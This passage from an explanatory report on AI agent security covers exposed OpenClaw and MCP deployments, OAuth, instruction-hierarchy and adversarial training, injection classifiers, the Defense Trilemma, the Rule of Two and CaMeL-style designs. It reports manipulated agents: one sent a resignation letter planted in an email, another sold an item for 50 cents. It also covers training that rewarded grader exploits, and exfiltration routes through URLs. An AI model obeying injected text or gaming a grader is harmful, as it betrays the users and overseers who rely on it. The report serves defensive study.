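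The 135,000 figure has the weakest support. It is more than three times SecurityScorecard's count of 40,214, and Constantinescu calls it a sharp jump from counts reported earlier the same day. New users can hardly explain a change that fast. But SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a count that kept rising after the first day, and CyberDesserts reports that exposure had fallen sharply by the end of March. If that is correct, the February peak was well above 63,070. A fair estimate is 20,000 to 40,000 in the earlier scans and considerably more at the February peak, with no reliable maximum.

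"Exposed" in these counts means only that the control page could be reached from the internet. Censys found that most pages still required a token. SecurityScorecard also estimated how many installations attackers could exploit, but its figures are hard to reconcile. SiliconANGLE reports 12,812 vulnerable installations, a share of 63%, but 12,812 is 45% of the addresses and 32% of the installations. A later SecurityScorecard article puts the share at 35.4%.

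### What OpenClaw's developers advise

The developers warn that no setup is "perfectly secure" and recommend starting with the smallest access that works. Their guidance assumes one trusted user, or one group of people who trust each other, for each Gateway. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority, so a company that lets everyone on Slack use it has in effect given them all access to the agent's files and accounts. For a shared business agent, they recommend a dedicated machine, a separate operating-system user and separate accounts, with no personal Google or Apple account signed in.

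They also publish a hardened configuration that owners can copy. It keeps the Gateway on loopback and protects it with a long random token, gives each sender a separate conversation history, and requires strangers on WhatsApp to pair first. It also turns off commands, file access and automation. The owner then turns tools back on for the agents she trusts.

With this configuration, the assistant from the supplier example couldn't search the company's files for the contract. It also couldn't do much of what people install OpenClaw for. It might still leak information it already has, because by default an agent with the messaging tool can send messages to other conversations and chat services. A separate setting can restrict this.

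A built-in command, the security audit, checks the installation for common mistakes. It finds missing authentication, files that other users of the computer can read, and sandbox settings that have no effect because the sandbox is off. It also flags deny lists that don't work as their owner expects, since these lists match only a command's exact name and not the text passed to it. The automatic repair is narrow by design. It restricts open groups, turns the removal of sensitive data from logs back on and tightens file permissions, but the owner has to make most other changes herself.

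The audit can't replace knowledge of the systems around OpenClaw. For example, if the Gateway runs in Docker, a common program for containers, blocking its port in the server's firewall may not close it. Docker sends traffic for published ports along a different path, which the usual firewall rules may not cover, and IPv6, the newer type of internet address, has separate rules. The developers suggest scanning the server from outside to see which ports are reachable.

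Credentials can also be misleading. A program that connects to the Gateway over the web with the shared token gets the owner's full authority, even if it asks for narrow permissions. OpenClaw also stores its conversations in ordinary files, which anyone with access to the folder can read. Good logs help the owner find out what went wrong, but a thief who obtains them gets a list of the agent's conversations.

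The developers usually don't treat a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also gets around authentication, a tool policy or the sandbox. They rank open access combined with tools as the first thing to fix and the choice of model as the last. This fits the assumption that a model may be fooled, but it leaves the owner to decide what a fooled model could do.

### What a guide for non-technical users asks

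Zheng and colleagues wrote their guide for students, office workers and others without a technical background. After installation, it asks them to restrict the control page to the local computer, change default credentials and turn on full logging. Its seven rules go further:

1. Run OpenClaw under a standard user account, never as administrator. This is an example of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access that its task needs.
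2. Install plugins only from the official store, and scan them first.
3. Use a sandbox for browsing, and distrust any sensitive action the agent proposes right after reading a page or message.
4. Back up important files and require confirmation before risky actions.
5. Keep API keys (long passwords for programs) out of chats, and store them in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to programs.
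6. Pay for the model with prepaid credit, so that a runaway agent stops when the money does.
7. Back up before updating, and wait three to five days unless the update fixes a security problem.

Some of these steps need no expertise. Prepaid credit, for example, limits the cost even if the user misunderstands everything else. Others are harder than the guide suggests, because the user has to create an operating-system account, edit a shell profile, judge whether a plugin's permissions make sense and recognise a security fix in the release notes. Storing a key in an environment variable keeps it out of the chat but doesn't necessarily hide it from commands the agent runs.

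The guide also recommends running the agent on a separate device or a virtual machine in the cloud, and describes this as "an effective air gap". The separation protects the owner's laptop, but a rented server isn't air-gapped, because the agent needs a network connection to work. Rented servers are also where Cruz saw people expose OpenClaw most often, so a beginner who uses one has to handle the networking problems too.

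Zheng and colleagues provide a skill that automates key security settings, which would save beginners a lot of work. However, they offer it on their own website, even though their second rule is to use only the official store. They haven't studied whether people can follow the guide or how much it protects them, and they name both as future work.

### OAuth in plain words

An agent that reaches a remote service through MCP needs a way to prove whose data it may use. The simplest is a static token or API key. Anyone who holds the key can use it, and it often stays valid until someone cancels it. OAuth is a standard procedure that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing her password with it.

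Suppose the employee connects her assistant to the company calendar:

1. The assistant invents a one-time secret and opens the calendar's login page in her browser, sending only a scrambled version of the secret.
2. She logs in on that page, sees what access the assistant wants and agrees.
3. The login service sends her browser back to the assistant's return address with a short-lived code.
4. The assistant exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. A thief who had intercepted the code couldn't use it without the secret.
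5. The assistant shows the token with each request. The token can be limited to reading the calendar, it can expire, and she can cancel it without changing her password.

OAuth establishes which program may act for which user. It can't detect whether the program is acting on the user's wishes or on a stranger's text, so a manipulated assistant still uses a valid token. The scope that the employee approved in step 2 then limits the damage.

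MCP makes the procedure more complicated. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that many different agents need to connect to a server that has no record of them. Dynamic client registration lets an agent register automatically. This is convenient, but an attacker can also register a program, with a return address the attacker controls, and then lure a user to the approval page. Many MCP servers also sit between the agent and another service, such as GitHub or Slack. Such a server has to check the agent's access while holding its own access to the other service, and it must keep each user's approval separate.

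The MCP specification has changed who has to deal with all this:

- The original version of November 2024 required no authentication for remote servers, so each server's operator had to decide whether to add any and how.
- In March 2025, OAuth became the required method for authentication over the web. Developers of agents had to implement the one-time secret, and those who ran login services had to support the standard.
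- The June 2025 version gave servers a standard way to tell an agent which login service to use. It also required a check that each token was meant for the server receiving it, so that a token for one server wouldn't work at another.
- Since November 2025, the preferred approach has been for an agent's developer to publish a document that identifies the program. Automatic registration remains mainly for older software.

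The developers of agents, servers and login services thus took over work that each operator once had to improvise. If they do their part, the user only has to log in and read what she approves. But the specification sets out how servers authenticate their callers without requiring every server to do it, so an operator can still put one online with no protection.

### What the scans of MCP servers found

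In their May 2026 measurement, Zhou and colleagues found 28,715 possible MCP servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices and confirmed that 7,973 were live. Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) relied on a static token or key.

An open server isn't always a problem, just as a public website needs no login. Most of the open servers that the researchers checked at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the 40.55% is a poor estimate of the share of servers that leak private data. But one belonged to a company's customer-management system. Its operator had meant it for internal use and forgotten the authentication, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

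The researchers then tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. Many of the flaws could expose sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account.

These 119 are not a random sample of the 2,428, because Zhou and colleagues could test only servers with dynamic registration, the feature that most often had flaws. Strict company access controls also kept them from testing 316 servers, which may well have been better protected. The result still undermines the idea that a login page proves a server is safe. Even an employee who reads the approval page carefully can be harmed by a mistake she has no way to see. Another 32 servers advertised OAuth but required no authentication.

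*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a July 2026 audit that confirmed 640 public MCP servers and tested 414 of them. Of those tested, 91.8% had no OAuth, but that figure includes any servers that require an API key instead, so it is not the share with no authentication. The comparable figure from the May study is 69.55%, and about two in five of those servers still required a token or key.

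The comparison is therefore between 91.8% and 69.55%, and even that gap doesn't show that security got worse between May and July. Padilla searched eleven sources, including code-sharing sites and MCP directories, and found a much smaller and probably quite different set of servers. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third round, 41.6% had disappeared by the fourth, about three days later.

Unlike a count of login methods, Padilla's audit shows what callers could do once connected. Across the confirmed servers, 687 tools could run system commands without access controls. Someone connecting an agent to a remote server can make one simple check without knowing any of the standards. If the server holds private data and the agent connects without a login or a key, other people can probably connect too.

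## The case for training the model to resist

Few people who install an agent understand OAuth scopes or container networking, and even an expert can't repair a flawed server that someone else runs. So OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models run many of these agents, put much of their effort into making the model itself resist manipulation. If the model ignores a supplier's instruction to forward a contract, the employee using it is safe from that attack even if she has configured nothing.

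### What the developers argue

The companies act on the assumption that users can't secure agents, though they rarely say so. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about the agent in Atlas, a web browser in which the agent clicks and types for the user. When OpenAI discovered a new class of attacks on the agent, the company trained a new version of the model and delivered it to all Atlas users, who didn't have to change any settings.

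Anthropic and OpenAI also think that a useful agent can't avoid reading text written by strangers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it argued that an agent has to browse websites and work with its user's data to be useful, and that any page it visits may carry an attack. OpenAI lists email attachments, calendar invites, shared documents and forums among the places where an agent may encounter hostile instructions.

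OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a kind of social engineering specific to conversational AI and compares it with phishing. In the Atlas post, OpenAI concedes that injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", so manipulation remains a risk to manage. Its goal is for users to be able to trust the agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security.

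OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to her, and a few may threaten her. Her employer trains her but expects that somebody will fool her anyway, so it also caps the refunds she can give.

Google takes a similar position. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) accept that training alone can't remove the weakness and aim to make attacks as difficult and expensive as possible.

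### Training on a ranking of sources

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in a prompt. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's messages, then tool output. They trained models to follow lower-ranked instructions that were consistent with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that weren't.

The first results were modest. The security researcher Johann Rehberger tested one of the first models with this training and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary" (quoted in Willison, *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*).

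OpenAI has since split the top rank into system and developer messages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that source *i* would accept. Going down the ranking, the model should narrow the set at each step:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if some response satisfies both;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise, which means ignoring source *i*.

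Suppose the developer requires an answer in JSON (a data format), the user wants the word "kiwi" in it, and a web page contains an instruction to write in plain prose. The model includes "kiwi" because a JSON answer can contain the word, but ignores the page's instruction because it conflicts with the developer's required format.

The rule settles conflicts, but the supplier's instruction doesn't strictly conflict with anything, because an assistant can both summarise the message and forward the contract. The rule alone would let the instruction through, so the training examples have to cover such cases. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) notes that Wallace and colleagues also trained models to ignore lower-ranked requests for unrelated tasks. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) adds that a model should ignore malicious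 instructions in tool output. The model then has to judge what is unrelated or malicious, which it can't do from a ranking alone.

Guo and colleagues describe three ways such training goes wrong. If the task is hard, the model may fail because it can't do the task, and the training then teaches it nothing about ranks. If a second language model grades the answers, the trained model can exploit the grader's mistakes. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever it sees a password.

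Their training set therefore uses very easy tasks, such as never revealing a certain PIN, and a short Python program checks each answer. It also includes harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing one counts as a failure. When the researchers left out these requests, the model resisted slightly more attacks, but its helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 77% to 61%.

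The full training also made GPT-5 Mini worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older model fell from 71% to 66%. But paid human attackers succeeded at only 11.7% of their assigned tasks, down from 36.2% before the training.

Developers who build agents on such a model have to label text correctly. If their software pastes a web page into the user's message, the page gets the user's rank. The ranking also doesn't help when the attacker's text is in a trusted place, as with the planted AGENTS.md file.

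### Training against automated attackers

A model that trains on a fixed list of attacks may learn little beyond the list. Developers therefore use one model to invent attacks on another, in a process called adversarial training. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Guo and colleagues' loop runs as follows:

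1. The software picks a task with a high-ranked instruction, such as keeping the PIN secret, and the program that checks answers to it.
2. An attacker model without safety training writes a lower-ranked message designed to make the target model break the instruction.
3. The software inserts the message and runs the target. The attacker sees whether the attack worked, revises the message and tries again, until it stops or uses up its budget.
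4. The target answers the final version several times. The program scores each answer, and an update to the target's weights makes the passing answers more likely.
5. The next round uses the improved target. The attacker model never changes, but its attacks get harder because it now has to beat a better opponent.

The researchers mix in ordinary tasks, such as writing and using tools, so that the target doesn't lose other abilities.

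For Atlas, OpenAI also trains the attacker. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which plays out what the browser agent would do and returns its full reasoning and actions. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over real ones. In one case, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter and never wrote the reply.

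A later OpenAI attacker, GPT-Red, learned by playing against defender models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to harden GPT-5.6. The Fake Chain-of-Thought attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on the largest GPT-5.6 model. Judging by its name, this attack appears to use the imitated reasoning that Ye and colleagues studied. GPT-Red also attacked a vending-machine agent in an OpenAI office and got it to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents.

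Google's method for Gemini 2.5 relied partly on worked examples. Shi and colleagues built them in three steps:

1. They generated many realistic conversations with different tools, user requests and kinds of private data.
2. They ran automated attacks on these conversations and collected thousands of injections that succeeded.
3. For each success, they produced a correct response by adding a warning to the prompt. They kept only responses that did the user's task and ignored the attacker's.

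The team then trained Gemini on the attacked conversations paired with the correct responses, and added reinforcement learning. They found no noticeable loss of general ability. But they tested Gemini with the same attack algorithms they had used in training, and admit that they can't quantify its protection against unknown methods. The strongest attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time through a calendar tool left out of training, compared with 53.6% through an email tool included in it.

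Anthropic uses reinforcement learning too. It plants prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to follow them, even when they appear urgent or authoritative.

Someone who deploys an agent gets these benefits by choosing a model trained to resist manipulation. They don't have to configure anything, but they can't easily check what the training covered. If Google's calendar result is typical, a company that connects its own unusual tools may get less protection than the developer found in testing.

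### Scanning what the agent reads

Developers also run separate detectors over incoming text. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's prompt in its Chrome extension, looking for hidden text, doctored images and deceptive buttons. If a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) flags something, the software adjusts Claude's behaviour. In Anthropic's own test of Opus 4.5, an attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with the improved safeguards.

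Classifiers can look for different signs. Shi and colleagues tried several:

- One measures how improbable a text is as language. It can catch strings of random characters, but it misses attacks in fluent English.
- Another compares the retrieved text with the model's response, and raises an alarm if the response seems to obey the text.
- A third never sees the retrieved text. It reads only the user's request and the response, and asks whether the one plausibly follows from the other. An attacker can't address this classifier directly, and it comes close to an automatic review of actions.

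A probe is a detector that reads the model's internal activations instead of the text. Shi and colleagues tested one that tracks the model's attention, or which parts of the prompt most influence its next word. They used a small open model because of the cost. Probes need access to these activations, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't add its own.

OpenAI is sceptical of detectors that classify inputs as good or bad before they reach an agent. It argues that these usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Anthropic's results don't contradict this, since its classifiers support a model trained to resist attacks, and its attacker combined techniques already known to work.

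In a product such as Anthropic's extension, scanning is already on. A company that builds its own agent has to scan every tool result, including those from MCP servers, decide what happens after an alarm, and choose how many false alarms to accept. Google's team set the first of its classifiers to flag 1% of harmless texts and considered that a high rate. At that rate, a scanner checking 200 harmless documents a day would raise about two false alarms.

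### Finding an attack, training on it and releasing an update

OpenAI combines these methods in a cycle. When its automated attacker finds a new class of successful attack, the company trains the agent to resist it, concentrating on the attacks that currently work, and releases the updated version. The recorded attacks also show where to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the prompt, and other software around the model. OpenAI can also imitate new techniques it sees criminals using and put them through the same cycle. When Atlas launched, Dane Stuckey described systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns (Fortune, 2025).

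The cycle protects users only if the company finds an attack before it harms too many people. OpenAI believes its computing power and access to its own models let it do this, and it reports that its automated attacker found strategies that human testers had missed. Anthropic, by contrast, found that human experts consistently beat automated systems at inventing new kinds of attack, and it employs a team of such experts.

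Atlas users receive new versions automatically, but a company that stays on an old model version or runs a downloaded model on its own machines has to make the switch itself. OpenAI still recommends that users keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions, because a broad instruction, such as to deal with all of one's email, gives an attacker more opportunity to manipulate the agent. Anthropic likewise warns users on a help page for its Chrome extension that risks remain despite its classifiers.

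### The Defense Trilemma

Critics object that none of this gives certainty. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) praised the progress in specific cases but wrote that preventing prompt injection in general is known to be impossible. A commenter on his post disagreed because he thought the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks and that a different architecture might work.

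Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, have proved an impossibility result for one kind of defence. They consider a wrapper, a program that receives each prompt and may rewrite it before the model reads it. Their setting has three parts:

- *X* is the space of all possible prompts. It is connected, which means that it forms a single piece. It is also a Hausdorff space, in which any two different prompts have neighbourhoods that don't overlap.
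- *f* gives each prompt a score for how badly the model behaves in response. The score is continuous, so similar prompts get similar scores. Prompts that score below a threshold τ are safe and those above it are unsafe, and at least one prompt of each kind exists.
- *D* is the wrapper, which turns a prompt *x* into *D(x)*.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no wrapper can combine three properties a designer would like: continuity (similar prompts lead to similar rewrites), utility preservation (*D(x)* = *x* for every safe prompt) and completeness (*f(D(x))* < τ for every prompt).

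A one-dimensional case shows why. Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with *f(x)* = *x* and τ = 0.5. The wrapper must return 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged, since they are all safe. If it is continuous, it must also return 0.5 unchanged. But *f*(0.5) = τ, so 0.5 isn't safe.

The general proof works the same way. The set of prompts that *D* leaves unchanged contains every safe prompt, and it is closed, meaning it includes its own limit points. In a connected space, the safe region can't include all its limit points, so one of them, a prompt *z* with *f(z)* = τ, lies just outside it. *D* leaves *z* unchanged because *z* is a limit point of safe prompts.

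A single prompt on the threshold may not matter. If the model's behaviour there is a polite refusal, the theorem is true but harmless, as the researchers acknowledge. Two further results extend it to more prompts. Suppose the score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between prompts, and the wrapper stretches distances by at most a factor *K*. Then

*f(D(x))* ≥ τ − *LK* · dist(*x*, *z*),

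so the wrapper can't push prompts near *z* far below the threshold. Some prompts also stay strictly unsafe if their scores rise steeply enough away from *z*, namely those with

*f(x)* > τ + ℓ(*K* + 1) · dist(*x*, *z*),

where ℓ is the fastest rate at which the score changes along the path from a prompt to its rewritten version. Such prompts need not exist. There are none if the score changes as fast along those paths as it does anywhere else.

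The argument depends on its assumptions. In the one-dimensional case, a wrapper that replaces every prompt from 0.5 upwards with 0 is complete and leaves safe prompts alone, but it isn't continuous. Many real filters have a similar jump because they block whatever scores above a cutoff. Bhatt and colleagues give input classifiers as an example of what they study, but then exclude blocklists and classifiers that make a yes-or-no decision.

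Real prompts are also strings of tokens, and a length limit makes their number finite. The result proved for finite sets is weaker. A complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every attack with the same harmless notice does this. It also destroys the evidence of the attack, so any logging has to happen before the filter runs.

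The paper's experiments use chat prompts that ask for unsafe content with varying directness, not agents that read tool output. In the most informative run, the theorem predicted that three of the tested prompts would stay unsafe. All three did, but so did 65 others that the theorem made no prediction about. In another run, wrappers that move prompts in jumps cut the number of unsafe prompts from 66 to zero, which is consistent with the theorem.

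Bhatt and colleagues also state that their result doesn't cover training, changes to a model's architecture, checks on its output, human review or systems that may reject a prompt. It therefore doesn't limit training, the developers' main method, but it does count against relying on a single filter that smoothly rewrites prompts. They recommend making behaviour at the threshold harmless, restricting the format and length of prompts, and monitoring for prompts that come close to the threshold.

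### Low rates and several layers

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a model will resist. Formal guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings, so the practical aim is to make attacks more expensive. Their highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini model cost less than $10 to build. If attacks rarely work, an attacker has to make many more attempts, which costs money and gives the defender more chances to notice.

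Whether a low success rate is tolerable depends on the number of attempts and the harm each success does. At 0.2%, the rate Schneier quotes for single attempts against Claude Opus 5 in one test, a million hostile messages reaching agents would succeed about 2,000 times. That might be tolerable if each success spoiled a summary, but not if each one emptied a bank account. Anthropic called even a 1% rate a "meaningful risk" in the announcement that it was opening its Chrome extension to more customers. None of the three companies' statements specifies what rate would be acceptable.

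Other layers of defense are meant to stop attacks that the model misses. OpenAI reports that most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT try to send private information to a third party, and that most of these fail because of the model's training. For the rest, a mechanism called Safe Url detects when information the agent learned in a conversation is about to be sent to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. OpenAI may never hear of attacks that succeeded unnoticed, so the cases it knows of could make training look more effective than it is.

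In Google's tests, a second layer of defense cut the success rate of the calendar attack on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. This layer was a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information. But the warning could also stop an assistant from sharing a document that its user wants to share, and Shi and colleagues suspect it would work less well against longer attacks than it did in their simple test.

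Two layers of defence often miss the same attacks, because a message that looks legitimate to the model will probably look legitimate to a second model too. Combining two mediocre defences therefore helps less than it would if they failed independently and their failure rates multiplied. When Guo and colleagues added a monitor to their trained model, the share of tasks on which human attackers succeeded fell only from 11.7% to 7.1%. Against fixed attacks, some extra safeguards made the trained model slightly less robust.

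The Decoder, a technology news site, calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. One difference is that every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, while a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next. Shi and colleagues worry most about universal attacks, which someone can build with few resources and use on many people at once. But a single update can also fix every copy, and a company can't fix its staff's weaknesses the same way.

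The customer service comparison also supports much of what critics of training say. Software enforces the cap on refunds, so it works even when the worker believes the liar. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, but says using one won't always be feasible or cost-effective. It advises companies to give an agent the same controls they would place on a human in the same job. Shi and colleagues likewise call adversarial training necessary but not sufficient, and write that nobody should deploy an agent with the model's training as its only protection.

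## The case for limiting what a deceived model can do

Many security researchers want ordinary software to make harmful actions impossible, so that a safeguard remains when a model's training fails. If the employee's assistant has no way to send a contract outside the company, the contract stays inside even if the supplier's message completely fools the model.

A component that fails at random 1% of the time may be good enough for many purposes, but an attacker searches for the inputs that make it fail and reuses them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, therefore calls 99% a failing grade in application security. A software rule that allows email only to the company's own addresses works the same way however well the injected text is written. The rule may contain a mistake, but once a programmer corrects it, rewording the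 attack won't bring the mistake back.

### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because the comparison suggests that a complete fix exists. A security team that believes this may buy a filter and assume the problem is solved. Similar flaws in ordinary software can be fixed completely. Some ARM processors, for example, separate commands from data by tagging each piece of memory with its purpose. In his view, language models lack this distinction, and training a model to rank instructions, marking text as data and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add it.

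He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The supplier can't open the company's files but the assistant can, so the supplier gets the assistant to do it. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable, so he wants designers to reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. He prioritizes deterministic safeguards, meaning software that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement, over attempts to keep malicious text out.

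He recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger can't read the company's contracts, so an assistant that has just opened a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. This would stop the attack, but the assistant would also be unable to answer a supplier's honest question about a contract.

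David C's argument shows that current models offer no guarantee, not that they fail often. Someone who can tolerate occasional failures may still prefer a well-trained model with more freedom. David C expects many organisations to misjudge this. Attackers exploited SQL injection most heavily around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few had protections. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults.

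### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave users a way to recognise a dangerous combination of tools. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

The employee's assistant has all three, because it can search the company's files, read mail from strangers and send mail. Taking away any one of them prevents the theft. MCP makes the combination easy to create by accident, since users connect tools from different sources. Sometimes a single tool has all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish what it found in a proposed change.

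Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, considers outward communication the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing network requests. With the mode on, injected text can still reach the model and spoil an answer. OpenAI's Dane Stuckey says the mode is for people at elevated risk, who will accept some loss of functionality.

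Cutting off an agent's communication takes more than blocking email. The agent can also leak data by writing it into a web address and then opening that address, loading an image from it, or showing it to the user as a link to click.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
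- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It changes something or communicates externally.

Property C covers more than Willison's third condition, because an agent that deletes files or makes payments can do harm without sending any data out. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it works in an environment with no real data. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person has to approve each draft. In the employee's case, dropping A would mean deciding whether to trust a supplier, and wrongly trusting one would let the attack in.

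An agent that needs all three properties has to work under supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. It can also start a new session with an empty prompt, or change its properties partway through. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The rule is easy to remember, but it treats very different kinds of access alike. An agent with A and C but no private data could still send spam, and one with A and B could still give its user false information. Meta acknowledges that the rule covers neither problem and can also fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

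### Six designs for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable security guarantees with current models, so they look for narrower agents that are still useful. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

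| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a listed action, if the attack is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Alter what goes into a planned call, such as the text of an email |
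| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only something like yes or no | Get that one document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles outside text only through placeholders, and a model without tools reads it | Corrupt the value behind a placeholder |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and software runs it | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
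| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the action the model took before the deletion |

A fixed plan offers limited protection if the planned tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that plans to use only two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injected instruction could still make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. Restrictions also make agents somewhat less useful. For example, an agent that queries a database but never sees the results can't judge whether they answer the user's question.

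For an email and calendar assistant, however, the researchers expect a sufficiently flexible plan to have little downside. They think it very unlikely that the choice and order of such an assistant's actions should depend on untrusted data.

### CaMeL and the supplier's message

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is the best-known design in which a model writes a program in advance. Its name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". As Willison explains, it has three main parts:

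- A planner, which is a language model that can arrange tool calls but sees only the user's request.
- A reader, which is a language model that processes untrusted text but can't call tools.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the planner's program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

If the employee asks for a summary of the supplier's message, the planner might write a program like this:

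```
message = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this message", message)
show_user(summary)
```

1. The planner writes these three lines without having seen the message.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and fetches the message, including the instruction to forward the contract. It records that `message` holds text from outside.
3. The interpreter gives the message to the reader. The reader may fall for the instruction, but it has no tools and can only return text. The interpreter stores that text and records that it derives from the message.
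4. The interpreter shows the summary to the employee, and the program ends.

Step 1 stops the forwarding because the program contains no search for the contract and no call that sends mail, and nothing the reader returns can add a line to it. But the attacker can still influence the summary, which might contain a wrong price or leave out a delay. It might also include a claim that the supplier urgently needs the contract at a new address, and the employee might then send it herself.

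The policy check matters more when the task itself requires sending something. Suppose the employee instead asks the assistant to send the supplier the contract mentioned in the message. The planner writes a program that has the reader find the contract's name and the recipient's address, then sends the email. The injected text can make the reader return the attacker's address. The program then runs as planned but sends the contract to the attacker.

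Willison's earlier design, the Dual LLM in the table, had this flaw, and he credits the CaMeL paper with pointing it out. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the message. If the policy allows mail only to trusted recipients, the interpreter doesn't send the contract to an unknown address, and the system can ask the employee to decide. The records can also include who may read a document, so a policy can stop the wrong contract from going to a genuine supplier. But if an attacker has taken over the supplier's real mailbox, every check passes for a contract the supplier is allowed to see.

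The design may also improve privacy. The reader's work is easier than the planner's, so a small model on the employee's own computer might be able to do it. The company that provides the planner would then never see her mail.

### Labels in FIDES and rules in Progent

FIDES also controls where data may go, but it does so through information flow control, which means labelling data by its source and sensitivity and enforcing in software where data with each label may go. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as labelling each value on entry and keeping the label attached until the agent tries to use the value. In the supplier example, the contract would be labelled "confidential", and the software would block the agent from attaching it to an outgoing email without having to recognise the supplier's message as an attack.

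The same label would block the email if the employee herself wanted to send the contract. Somebody therefore has to decide when the software may lift a label, and attackers can target each exception. Ma and colleagues object that label systems usually divide sources into trusted and untrusted in the same way for every task. If the user asks the agent to take a payment address from a supplier's email, such a system has to either refuse the request or trust the email.

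Progent controls tool calls instead of data. A language model reads the user's task and writes rules that allow or deny particular calls, and ordinary software enforces them. If the task is to summarize email, the rules might allow reading mail and deny sending it. Progent can also change its rules as tool results arrive, which gives the agent more freedom than a fixed plan would.

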